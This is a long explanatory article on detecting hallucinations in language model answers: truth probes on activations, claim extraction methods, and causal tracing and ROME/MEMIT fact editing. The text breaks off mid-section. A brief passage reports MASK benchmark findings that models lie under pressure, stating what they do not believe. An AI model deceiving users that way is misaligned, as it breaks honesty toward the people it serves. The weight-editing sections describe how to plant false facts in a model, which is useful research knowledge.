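# Checking each claim in a language model's answer against what the model internally represents as true

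## What the check compares, and the background it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one short piece at a time. Its answers read smoothly whether or not they are true, and a long answer often mixes true statements with false ones, which researchers call hallucinations. The usual way to find the false ones is to look each statement up. Researchers have also tried to find them by running each statement through a model, recording the numbers the model computes, and estimating from those numbers whether the model treats the statement as true.

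### One claim about Alexander Vovin

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of this kind. In its example, a user asks a model about Alexander Vovin, a linguist who worked mainly on Japanese, and the model writes a biography. A second language model then breaks the biography into atomic claims, which are statements of one fact each that a reader can judge true or false without the surrounding text. One of these is "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences."

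That claim, which is false, goes back into the model that wrote the biography. The model's resulting internal numbers then go to a truth probe, a small classifier trained to predict from such numbers whether a statement is true. The probe gives the claim a 0.4838 probability of being true.

The biography names the wrong institution, but Vovin did belong to a learned academy. *In memoriam Alexander Vovin (1961–2022)* (Jankowski, 2022) records his election to the Academia Europaea, and *Alexander Vovin* (Haverling, Agosti and colleagues, 2022), a notice from that academy, dates it to 2015. The score of 0.48 might reflect a confusion between the two institutions, but a model with no information about Vovin's memberships might produce the same score. The verdict also depends on the cut-off. The check narrowly flags the claim with a cut-off of 0.5 and accepts it with a cut-off of 0.45.

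### Assertion, belief and fact

The biography says without hedging that Vovin was a fellow, the model's internal state leans neither way, and in fact he was not a fellow. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses S for what the model states, B for what it believes, and T for what is true. A model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and it intends the reader to accept S. A model can therefore be wrong about many things without lying, and being well informed doesn't prevent it from lying.

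The two kinds of failure do not rise and fall together. Ren and colleagues found that, among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They ask each model the same thing three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. A truth probe tries to identify the same belief from the model's internal state, without asking the model anything. Whether that state counts as a belief is disputed, so until the evidence has been presented, the word is best read as shorthand for what the model represents as true.

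The check, then, sets S against B. It has no access to T. For a claim that the answer asserts, and a probe that works perfectly, the possibilities look like this:

| The model's internal verdict | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as true | Passes, correctly | Passes, and the error goes unnoticed |
| Treats it as false | False alarm | Flagged, correctly |
| No settled verdict | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |

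The problem case is the top right. If training had led the model to represent Vovin's membership in the American Academy as true, a perfect probe would report a high probability and the mistake would stay in the biography. A better probe wouldn't help, because the probe would already be reporting the model's state correctly.

*D-Score* (2026), which proposes another detector of this family, builds the limit into its definitions. It counts a text as an "internal hallucination" only if the text contains an unsupported claim to which the model assigns low truth belief. Truth belief is the probability that an ideal, calibrated probe would assign to the claim, given the model's internal states. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 48% of the claims it scores at 0.48 are true. The user sets the tolerance that defines "low", which must be below one half. With a tolerance of 0.3, the Vovin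 claim would count as an ordinary error about which the model was undecided, even if 0.48 were the ideal probe's score.

### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Llama 3, the model family Han and colleagues used for most of their experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises every list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for each possible next token.

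A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They stay the same for every text, and they store whatever information the model has about Vovin. Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers in the lists, and the model computes them afresh for each text. The smallest model in the Llama 3 paper has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer; the largest has 405 billion weights, 126 layers and 16,384 activations. A claim fifteen tokens long therefore produces about two million activations in the small model and about 31 million in the large one.

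A truth probe reads activations. It can therefore pick up stored knowledge only if processing the claim brings that knowledge into the activations.

A classifier on activations is a simple thing by comparison. In the plainest version that Han and colleagues use, the input is the list at one layer for one token, usually the claim's last. For the 8-billion-weight model that makes 4,096 numbers, written **h**. The classifier multiplies each of them by its own coefficient, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

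p = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + b))

The coefficients **w** are learned from claims already labeled true or false. This training doesn't change the language model. The vector **w** is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a claim's score depends on how far along that direction it lies. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction. Some four thousand coefficients are too few to store an encyclopedia's worth of facts, so when a probe is right about an obscure linguist, the information must have come mostly from the model.

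### Recall, false positive rate and AUROC

In an invented example, a biography contains ten claims, four of them false. The probe estimates the probability that each claim is true, giving 0.10, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.75 for the false claims and 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for the true ones. The check flags every claim below 0.5.

It catches three of the four false claims, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the six true claims, a false positive rate of about 17%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 removes the false alarm but reduces recall to 50%. With any detector of this kind, choosing a cut-off means trading recall against false alarms.

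AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all cut-offs in one number. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one false and one true claim in which the false claim got the lower probability. Here that is 21 of 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't require agreeing on a cut-off first, and most work on truth probes reports it.

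This measure doesn't account for how rare false claims are. If a better-informed model makes 1,000 claims, 40 of them false, a check with the same recall and false positive rate catches 30 errors and raises 160 false alarms, so only about one flag in six is correct. For this reason, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports a second measure that tracks how often a flagged claim is false.

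### Checking against documents instead

The established alternative compares claims with documents. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. They had models write biographies, split each one into atomic facts, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

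The splitting matters because sentences are too coarse. In ChatGPT's biographies a sentence held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. ChatGPT, in its early 2023 version, scored 58%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it: a program fetches relevant passages, and a language model reads them and judges the fact true or false. The automated score came within two percentage points of the human one for a whole set of biographies, though it was less reliable on single facts. (They use "recall" for how much of a person's life a biography covers, which is a different thing from a detector's recall.)

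The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. SAFE, a later system, replaces the fixed source with live web search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses the same kind of splitting and then searches Google, an approach that suits facts that change.

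Whether a source supports a claim is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. When Min and colleagues checked 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found a single Wikipedia sentence that contradicted the fact in only 13 cases. In seven others, the person's page didn't mention something one would expect it to, such as an actor's gifts to charity. Such an omission is poor evidence against a donation, though it would be decent evidence against a film role. Three were annotators' mistakes, including one about a man's job at a newspaper, which Wikipedia recorded on the newspaper's page but not on his.

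Still, unlike activations, documents can expose a mistake that the model is fully confident in, and they can cover events after its training ended. A reader can also inspect them, whereas a probe gives only a number. For an ordinary factual question with good sources available, looking up the answer seems to be the better test.

One reason to check claims without sources is to save money. Han and colleagues put the cost of SAFE-style checking at about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two thirds of it for search queries. Vazhentsev and colleagues add that searching takes from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim and may return irrelevant passages that mislead the checker. In their alternative, the checker sees only the claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and must score it using only information already in the model.

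Checking claims without retrieved documents lowers accuracy less than one might expect, at least with small models. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested three small models on nine datasets. Having a model rate each claim after reading five search snippets gave an average AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.733 for the best method that read activations. On the Llama model the two tied at 0.777, and the activation method took about a twentieth of the computing time. Five snippets is little evidence to check a claim against, so these results don't show how well retrieval works in general. The much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.840 rating the same claims with no search at all, which suggests that what the checking model knows can matter more than whether it searches.

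Another reason is that a document can show that a claim is false, but not whether the model represented it as false when writing it. Distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake therefore requires some access to B.

Even so, the probe is only partly independent of sources. It needs labelled claims to learn from, and Han and colleagues got their labels from retrieval-based checkers of this kind, treating the checkers' verdicts as true. The finished probe consults no documents, but any systematic error in those labels can affect its coefficients.

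### The argument for the check

Laid out as an argument, the case for checking an answer from the inside has five premises.

1. A second model can split an answer into claims without changing what it says. Even the Vovin example bends this a little. The biography has "is a fellow" and the extracted claim has "was". Vovin died in April 2022, so in an answer written later the present tense is an error of its own, and the rewording removes it before the probe sees anything.

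2. The model holds an internal verdict on each claim. It may hold none on many. A score near one half could reflect real indecision, or it could be what comes out when a probe meets a claim about which the model has nothing stored.

3. A probe can read that verdict from the activations. The worry is that it reads something else. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, and truth is only one candidate. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of its biographies became more obscure. A probe that detected nothing but obscurity would therefore beat guessing across a mixed set of biographies, and yet it couldn't tell the true claims about Vovin from the false ones.

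4. A bad verdict is informative. As evidence that a claim is false, it is worth only as much as the model's knowledge of the subject. As evidence that the model asserted something it did not hold true, it could be worth a good deal even when the model is badly informed.

5. The errors of the separate steps stay tolerable when the steps run one after another. A false statement that the splitting step drops never reaches the probe, and no improvement to the probe will recover it. A true sentence that the splitting step garbles may arrive as a false claim, in which case the flag is right about the claim and wrong about the answer.

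## Atomic claims and what extraction loses

The number of mistakes the second model makes when splitting an answer into claims depends partly on what we expect of a claim, and some reasonable expectations conflict.

### What a claim should be

An atomic claim should make sense by itself, but Min and colleagues asked only for a short sentence conveying one piece of information, and some of their sample facts can't be understood alone. For example, a reader who sees only "He is successful" can't tell who he is or what would count as success.

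A single claim should have four properties:

- It asserts one thing.
- It follows from the answer, so that it must be true if the answer is true. Researchers call this entailment.
- It stands alone, meaning that it keeps its sense without the text around it.
- It is checkable, which rules out opinions, advice and vague generalities.

The list as a whole should also cover the answer, with all of its checkable information in one claim or another.

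Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, drop the requirement that a claim assert only one thing. They point out that there is no natural point at which to stop splitting claims. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California exists." They add that earlier studies did not consistently find that smaller claims improved fact-checking.

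That seems fair for checks against documents, where the checker can explain which half of a claim failed. But a probe returns one number, so if California had a ban and New York didn't, a score of 0.4 for the joint claim wouldn't show which half was false.

Some evidence suggests that small units also help when the information comes from the model itself. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that mostly compare a statement with other answers the model gives to the same prompt. On biographies written by five models, the best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 on claims, compared with 0.65 to 0.72 on whole sentences.

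Claims can be too small, though. Bouchard and colleagues tried a method that turns each claim into a question and measures whether the model answers it consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is hard to turn into a good question. Asking for her profession invites several right answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, and asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. On the same biographies, this method scored only 0.62 to 0.65. Ren and colleagues identify a model's belief partly by asking it related questions, and a very small claim may leave few good ones to ask there too.

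### Standing alone conflicts with asserting one thing

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) illustrates the conflict with a sentence from an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino, which wrongly calls him an influential director of the 1930s. Splitting the sentence gives three claims: he was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential in directing. Only the second is false, but none of the three includes his name.

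A model rewrites the extracted claims so that each stands alone. For example, "He was a director" becomes "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director." Only the name was missing, but the model also added a decade. It does the same to the other two claims, so one mistake in the biography makes all three claims false.

Reversing the steps causes a different problem. If the model first rewrites each sentence to stand alone and then splits it, the background it added becomes separate claims. "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" then appears once for every sentence where the model added that description, and each repetition counts as another true claim.

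Wanner and colleagues measured how much these choices matter, using the biographies written by 12 models and released by Min and colleagues. FActScore's automatic checker found 33% of the bare claims supported, and 46% after a model rewrote the same claims to stand alone. Their own method, DnDScore, gives the checker both the bare claim and a fuller version, and tells it to judge the bare claim in light of the fuller one. With DnDScore, between 42% and 62% of claims were supported, depending on the splitting method and the context supplied.

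Because the biographies were the same throughout, the experiment shows that a factuality score depends partly on the extractor. It doesn't show which method is best, since a higher score isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

### Two extractors, one paragraph

To extract claims, FActScore splits an answer into sentences and sends each one, without the surrounding sentences, to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The prompt contains eight sample sentences with their lists of facts, and InstructGPT writes a similar list for the new sentence.

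The samples in the prompt encourage overlapping claims. One splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into "Collins became an astronaut" and four longer versions, which add his group, his selection, NASA and the year 1963. A wrong year would therefore make one of the five claims false, while a wrong profession would make all five false.

One sample contains a claim that doesn't follow from its sentence. Collins was a back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but the list includes "He served as the Command Module Pilot." A fact-checker would pass this claim because it is true, as Collins later held that post on Apollo 11.

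When human fact-checkers revised InstructGPT's lists of facts, they split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, evidently because they divided text into single facts differently than the model did.

Claimify, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, uses more steps and more context.

1. A program cuts the answer into sentences and attaches neighboring sentences to each.
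2. In the selection stage, a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable. If only part of it is checkable, the model rewrites it to keep that part. A neutron star that spins at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the number and loses the adjective.
3. In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows two readings. It asks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. If not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
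4. In the decomposition stage, the model splits what remains into standalone claims, and usually puts inferred words in brackets so that a reader can spot them.

The model attempts the selection and disambiguation stages three times each, and a sentence needs two successes out of three to go on.

Microsoft's blog post about Claimify shows the system's output for an overview of emerging markets that GPT-4o wrote from news articles. The table below paraphrases one paragraph of that overview. The middle column is a handmade imitation of FActScore's sample lists, and the right-hand column summarizes the output Microsoft published.

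| Sentence in the answer | Split in FActScore's manner | Claimify's output |
|---|---|---|
| Public health crises, like the one in Derna, Libya, remain a concern in emerging markets. | Such crises remain a concern. Derna is in Libya. Derna had a public health crisis. | Such crises are a concern in emerging markets. Derna is an example of one. |
| Floods after two dams collapsed caused destruction and made healthcare harder to reach. | There were floods. Two dams collapsed. The collapse caused the floods. The floods caused destruction. The destruction made healthcare harder to reach. | Four claims, all naming Derna: the flooding, its cause, the destruction and the effect on healthcare. |
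| The U.N. found that the resulting dirty water made many residents ill, highlighting the need for better water management. | The water was dirty. Many residents fell ill. The U.N. found that the water made them ill. Water management needs to improve. | None |
| Afghanistan and Sudan have had challenges similar to Libya's. | Afghanistan has had challenges similar to Libya's. Sudan has had challenges similar to Libya's. | Six claims: each country has had challenges with public health crises, with catastrophic flooding and with contaminated water. |

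Claims in the middle column can lose their context. "Two dams collapsed" doesn't mention Derna, so the collapse of two dams anywhere would make it true. Claimify fixes this in the second row.

It does worse in the third row. The model couldn't determine whether the U.N. itself had called for better water management or the writer had added that thought, so it discarded the whole sentence, including the U.N.'s finding about illness, which was clear on either reading.

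In the fourth row, Claimify expands a vague similarity into three specific problems per country. One of them, contaminated water, comes from the sentence it had just discarded. The answer contains no definite claim that water in Sudan is contaminated, so if a probe gave that claim a low score, the error would be in the extraction.

### How Claimify scored

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Three annotators marked whether each of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample did. The researchers then used GPT-4o to run Claimify and three other extractors: SAFE, Wanner and colleagues' DnD, and VeriScore, which is designed to extract only verifiable claims.

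| Extractor | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements kept out | Verdict changed when context was restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |

For the two middle columns, GPT-4o broke each sentence into pieces of information, labeled each piece checkable or not, and looked for it among the extracted claims. DnD captures nearly everything, including opinions. VeriScore avoids opinions but misses almost half of the checkable pieces. Claimify best balances capturing checkable pieces with leaving out opinions, but it still misses about one checkable piece in eight.

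The last column comes from a neater experiment. It is hard to judge from reading a claim whether it stands alone. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if Smith was talking about electric vehicles, a search may turn up his opposition to regulating something else. "The court" that halted the Florida recount looks incomplete, although only one court fits that description.

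Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched Google separately for the short and full versions, and compared the verdicts. The verdict changed for about one in nine of the claims Claimify extracted. Some of those changes may be noise, since a difference in wording alone can change which pages a search returns.

GPT-4o judged its own output, which might inflate the scores of all four extractors. But in spot checks, the authors agreed with it on 75 of 80 entailment labels and 97% of coverage labels. The test of whether an extractor recognizes factual sentences also excluded those that Claimify had set aside as ambiguous, so it didn't count them as omissions. Ambiguous sentences and broken fragments together made up 9% of the total.

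### Sentences that resist splitting

FActScore's eight sample sentences are plain biographical statements. None contains a hedge, negation, condition, quotation, comparison or causal claim, all of which make a sentence difficult to split.

Hedges are especially hard to handle when checking an answer against what the model represents as true. Suppose an answer had said that Alexander Vovin "may have been" a fellow of the American Academy, and the model's internal probability was 0.48. The answer would match the internal state rather well. If the extractor removes the hedge, the check reports an overconfident assertion that the model never made, but if the extractor keeps it, the claim is so weak that hardly anything could make it false. Claimify discards some hedged sentences, such as one about what regenerative medicine "could revolutionize", but keeps forecasts that the answer attributes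 to experts. It would be better to compare the strength of the hedge with the probe's probability, but a list of unhedged claims doesn't allow this.

An extractor can turn a negated sentence into a claim that is stronger than the original. "No trial has shown that the drug prevents strokes" doesn't imply that the drug fails to prevent them. Similarly, an extractor shouldn't split "The two dams did not both collapse" into a denial for each dam, because one of them may have collapsed.

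Dropping a condition tends to make a claim misleading but not strictly false. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when members have broken their obligations. Without the condition, the claim is that the organization has supported trade barriers. This follows from the sentence, so it would pass an entailment test, but a fact-checker who knows the organization's general policy would probably reject it.

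Quotations contain two claims, one about what somebody said and one about the world. A simple extraction prompt turned the sentence on Derna's water into the claims that the U.N. found contaminated water and that the water made many residents ill. The first is wrong, since the finding was about the link between water and illness. The second omits the U.N. Losing the attribution can be serious for a probe. If an answer accurately reports that a flat-earther thinks the Earth is flat, a probe that checks only whether the Earth is flat would flag the answer.

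Comparisons often concern a group as a whole. If cars and trucks together are the largest source of greenhouse gases from transport, it doesn't follow that cars alone are the largest source, or that trucks alone are. An extractor that tends to make one claim per noun will produce both of these claims.

Causal claims are hard to make atomic. The simple prompt turned the statement that inflation had driven down Argentina's currency into "Argentina's currency value has plunged", dropping the cause. Claimify keeps the cause, but its claim also presupposes the fall, so a low score could mean either that the currency held its value or that something else drove it down. Extracting both versions would let a probe score the fall separately.

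### True claims in a misleading order

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test for this, MontageLie, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a language model break each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy before they break up, and she goes out with John afterwards. If the story puts the outing first, the violence looks like a reaction to it.

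Each system had the source text and had to score the true summaries above the shuffled ones. FActScore's method reached an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. GPT-4o-mini, the model FActScore used to verify its claims, reached 0.64 when it judged the text as a whole, the best result among the existing methods tested.

This doesn't quite prove that atomic claims are inadequate, because an extractor could write down "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John", which is a single, checkable and false claim. Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, does something similar. It verifies the order of events as well as the events themselves, and beats the earlier claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. But twenty events have 190 pairs whose order might need checking, and a writer can also mislead through emphasis or omission. Min and colleagues warn that their FActScore metric may not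 suit text with intentional or implicit deception.

### How often extraction goes wrong

Bouchard and colleagues call their extraction step highly reliable. Two of them read 410 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses, some biographical and some about science and geography. They judged 409 claims (99.8%) faithful to the response, found 13 (3.2%) that did not stand alone, and noticed three missing claims. The 13 claims that depended on their context average nearly one per response.

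In *VETSCORE*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) examined claim extraction from 120 segments of answers to veterinary questions, most of them about a sentence long, and found problems in 11 (9%). The meaning had changed slightly in five segments, three were only partly split, two had an unresolved reference, and one yielded uninformative claims. They found no invented claims and no omissions, and correcting the faults barely changed the final scores.

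The two results are closer than they look, because one counts claims and the other counts segments. Segments in Kartáč and colleagues' full dataset contain about 4.2 claims each. If each faulty segment contained one faulty claim, roughly 2% of claims would be faulty.

Microsoft, however, calls claim extraction "surprisingly error-prone". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Microsoft treats an extracted opinion as a mistake, while Bouchard and colleagues let the extractor include opinions and filter them out later. That difference explains much of why DnD and SAFE did poorly in Claimify's evaluation, since neither has instructions for sentences without factual claims.

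Some texts are also harder to split into claims than others. Biographies and lists of facts about mountains or chemical elements split easily, whereas an overview of emerging markets is full of forecasts, attributions and advice. Kartáč and colleagues cite a study of medical answers in which FActScore produced many redundant, incomplete or invented claims. Their own extractor did much better on veterinary answers, perhaps because it used a newer model and its input included all the preceding text back to the last heading.

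Estimates of what extraction loses also depend on how it is checked. Bouchard and colleagues' readers noticed three missing claims in 15 responses, but GPT-4o, checking for each element separately, found that Claimify had missed 12% of the elements. A person comparing a list with a text will probably notice a missing sentence but may overlook a missing qualifier. Similarly, people reading the claims found that 3.2% failed to stand alone, while restoring the context changed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims.

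When extracting claims from plain factual prose, recent extractors seem to add very little that isn't in the text. They probably drop qualifications more often, and a faithfulness test can easily miss this because a claim without its condition often still follows from the original sentence.

### The probe reads the extractor's wording

These evaluations assess claims by their meaning. Paraphrasing a claim usually makes little difference when a checker searches documents, because the paraphrase leads to much the same evidence. But a probe's input is the activations that the reader model computes from particular tokens, so rewording a claim changes that input even if the meaning stays the same.

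If the probe is logistic, Vovin's score of 0.4838 corresponds to a total of about −0.065 before the logistic function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Any rewording that raised the total by just 0.07 would put the claim above a cut-off of 0.5.

Rewriting claims to stand alone adds to the problem. The method Wanner and colleagues tested turned a bare claim about Liam Neeson into one about "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland". The probe gives one score for the whole string, and a familiar, true description might raise that score regardless of the fact at issue. DnDScore avoids this by telling its checker which part to judge, but a probe can't take instructions. Min and colleagues similarly instructed their human annotators to read each fact in the light of its original sentence, so a claim placing Marie Curie at the Sorbonne would count as supported only if she was there when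 she won her prize.

The extractor may also add knowledge the writer model lacked. Metropolitansky and Larson raise this objection to the method used on the Neeson claim, which resolves ambiguous names from the extractor's memory. If the extractor picks the wrong person, the probe scores a claim about somebody else. The extractor may also silently correct a mistake, so that the probe scores a claim the writer model never made and the original error goes undetected.

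Reading the activations while the model writes its own sentence would avoid the rewording. Where extraction is necessary, an easy precaution is to have the extractor phrase each claim in several ways and compare the scores. If some scores fall above the cut-off and others below it, the verdict depends on the extractor's choice of words.

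## Where facts are stored, and whether a claim can be checked there

The simplest way to check a claim against a model's internals would be to look up the fact in its weights. If the model stored Alexander Vovin's memberships in one known place, a program could read the academy from there and compare it with the claim. The program would need no truth probe, labeled examples or cut-off, and the extractor's choice of words would hardly matter. It could also distinguish a model that has the wrong academy stored from one that has nothing stored, which a score of 0.48 can't do.

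Checking a claim where the model stores the relevant fact works only if facts are stored in specific places. Experiments published in 2022 suggested that they are, at least roughly, and led to a family of methods for rewriting single facts. Later experiments have considerably weakened the case for localized storage.

Both sides of the argument depend on what happens inside a layer. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, using several attention heads that each do this separately. The feedforward part works on each token by itself. Both add their results to the activations the token already has:

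**h**(l) = **h**(l−1) + **a**(l) + **m**(l)

Here **h**(l) is a token's list of activations after layer l, **a**(l) is what attention adds, and **m**(l) is what the feedforward part adds. Because layers add to the list rather than replace it, something layer 5 adds can still be there at layer 30.

### Tracing a fact through the activations

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and ran each prompt in three ways.

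1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record all the activations and the probability P of the right answer, "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model no longer has a clear subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to P\*.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put the clean activations back. The model computes the rest as usual and arrives at a probability P\*(restored).

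The total effect of the noise is P − P\*. The indirect effect of the restored activations is P\*(restored) − P\*, which is how much of the lost probability they recover on their own. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the larger model GPT-J, where "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring the activations at one place raised the probability to 0.5, their indirect effect would be about 0.5.

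Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feedforward parts, whose contributions at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The last layers at the end of the prompt were also important, as expected, since the model predicts the next word from there.

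Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward modules in the middle layers take a representation of the subject as input and output properties the model has memorized about it. Attention in higher layers then carries this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. So even the best-known argument that facts are stored in a particular place narrows it only to a range of layers and a position in the sentence.

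In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that many facts don't show the pattern of two separate sites when traced individually.

### Rewriting one fact

Causal tracing tests activations, but a model stores its facts in weights. To test the weights, Meng and colleagues tried to change one fact by editing one weight matrix, a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

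A feedforward part has two weight matrices. ROME treats the second, **W**, as a memory that receives a key and returns a value. The key **k**\* represents the subject, and the researchers obtain it by averaging the matrix's input at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with the name. To find the new value **v**\*, they search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it appears as the feedforward output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is from drifting. The edited matrix is then

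**Ŵ** = **W** + **Λ**(**C**⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ, with **Λ** = (**v**\* − **Wk**\*) / ((**C**⁻¹**k**\*)ᵀ**k**\*)

Multiplying **Ŵ** by **k**\* gives exactly **v**\*, so the memory now returns the new value for the Space Needle. The researchers used Wikipedia to estimate the matrix **C**, which summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces. **C** directs the change away from those keys, so other subjects keep their values as far as possible.

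Suppose, for example, that a memory has only two weights and that an output of 1 means Seattle and −1 means Paris. The Space Needle's key is (0.8, 0.6), and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). The weights (5, −5) store both locations correctly, since 5 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.6 = 1 and 5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.8 = −1. Using the formula to move the Space Needle to Paris changes the weights to about (−0.71, −0.71), which gives −1 for both buildings, so the Louvre's stored location stays the same. Both weights had to change, and neither stored only the Space Needle's location, since each helped store the Louvre's too.

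The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, and the formula generally changes nearly all of them a little. A successful edit therefore shows that one matrix can control what the model says about a subject, but not that the fact was stored in its own set of entries.

The edits worked well. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field in GPT-2 XL from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

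On 7,500 false facts from the CounterFact test set, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary training on the new fact also changed the answer every time, but reduced that last figure to 40.4%. ROME worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, the same location that causal tracing had identified. This agreement is probably the strongest evidence that facts are stored in particular places in the model.

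A successor called MEMIT edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, it looks for the change **Δ** that minimizes

λ₁‖(**W** + **Δ**)**K** − **V**‖² + λ₂‖(**W** + **Δ**)**K**₀ − **V**₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, with keys **K** and values **V**. The second is the disturbance to the old ones, and the two λs set how much each matters. Liu, Liu and colleagues tested such edits on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, and they still worked with 10,000 facts when the method handled them all at once. When the facts arrived in sequence, both MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, broke down after about 2,000 edits, and the model also became much worse at the unrelated task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. If every fact had its own slot, filling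 one wouldn't affect the others and the order wouldn't matter. The researchers also derive a sequential update that reproduces the all-at-once result, so the failure comes from how changes accumulate in shared weights, not from a lack of capacity.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how a stored fact gets from the weights to the answer. For each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, like "Beats Music is owned by". They then blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the model needed to produce the answer.

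First, the early feedforward parts add information about the subject to the last token of its name. Converting that token's activations into the words they most favor roughly shows this information. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the words include "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 most favored words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feedforward parts reduced that share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

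Second, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. Blocking the last token's access to words other than the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.

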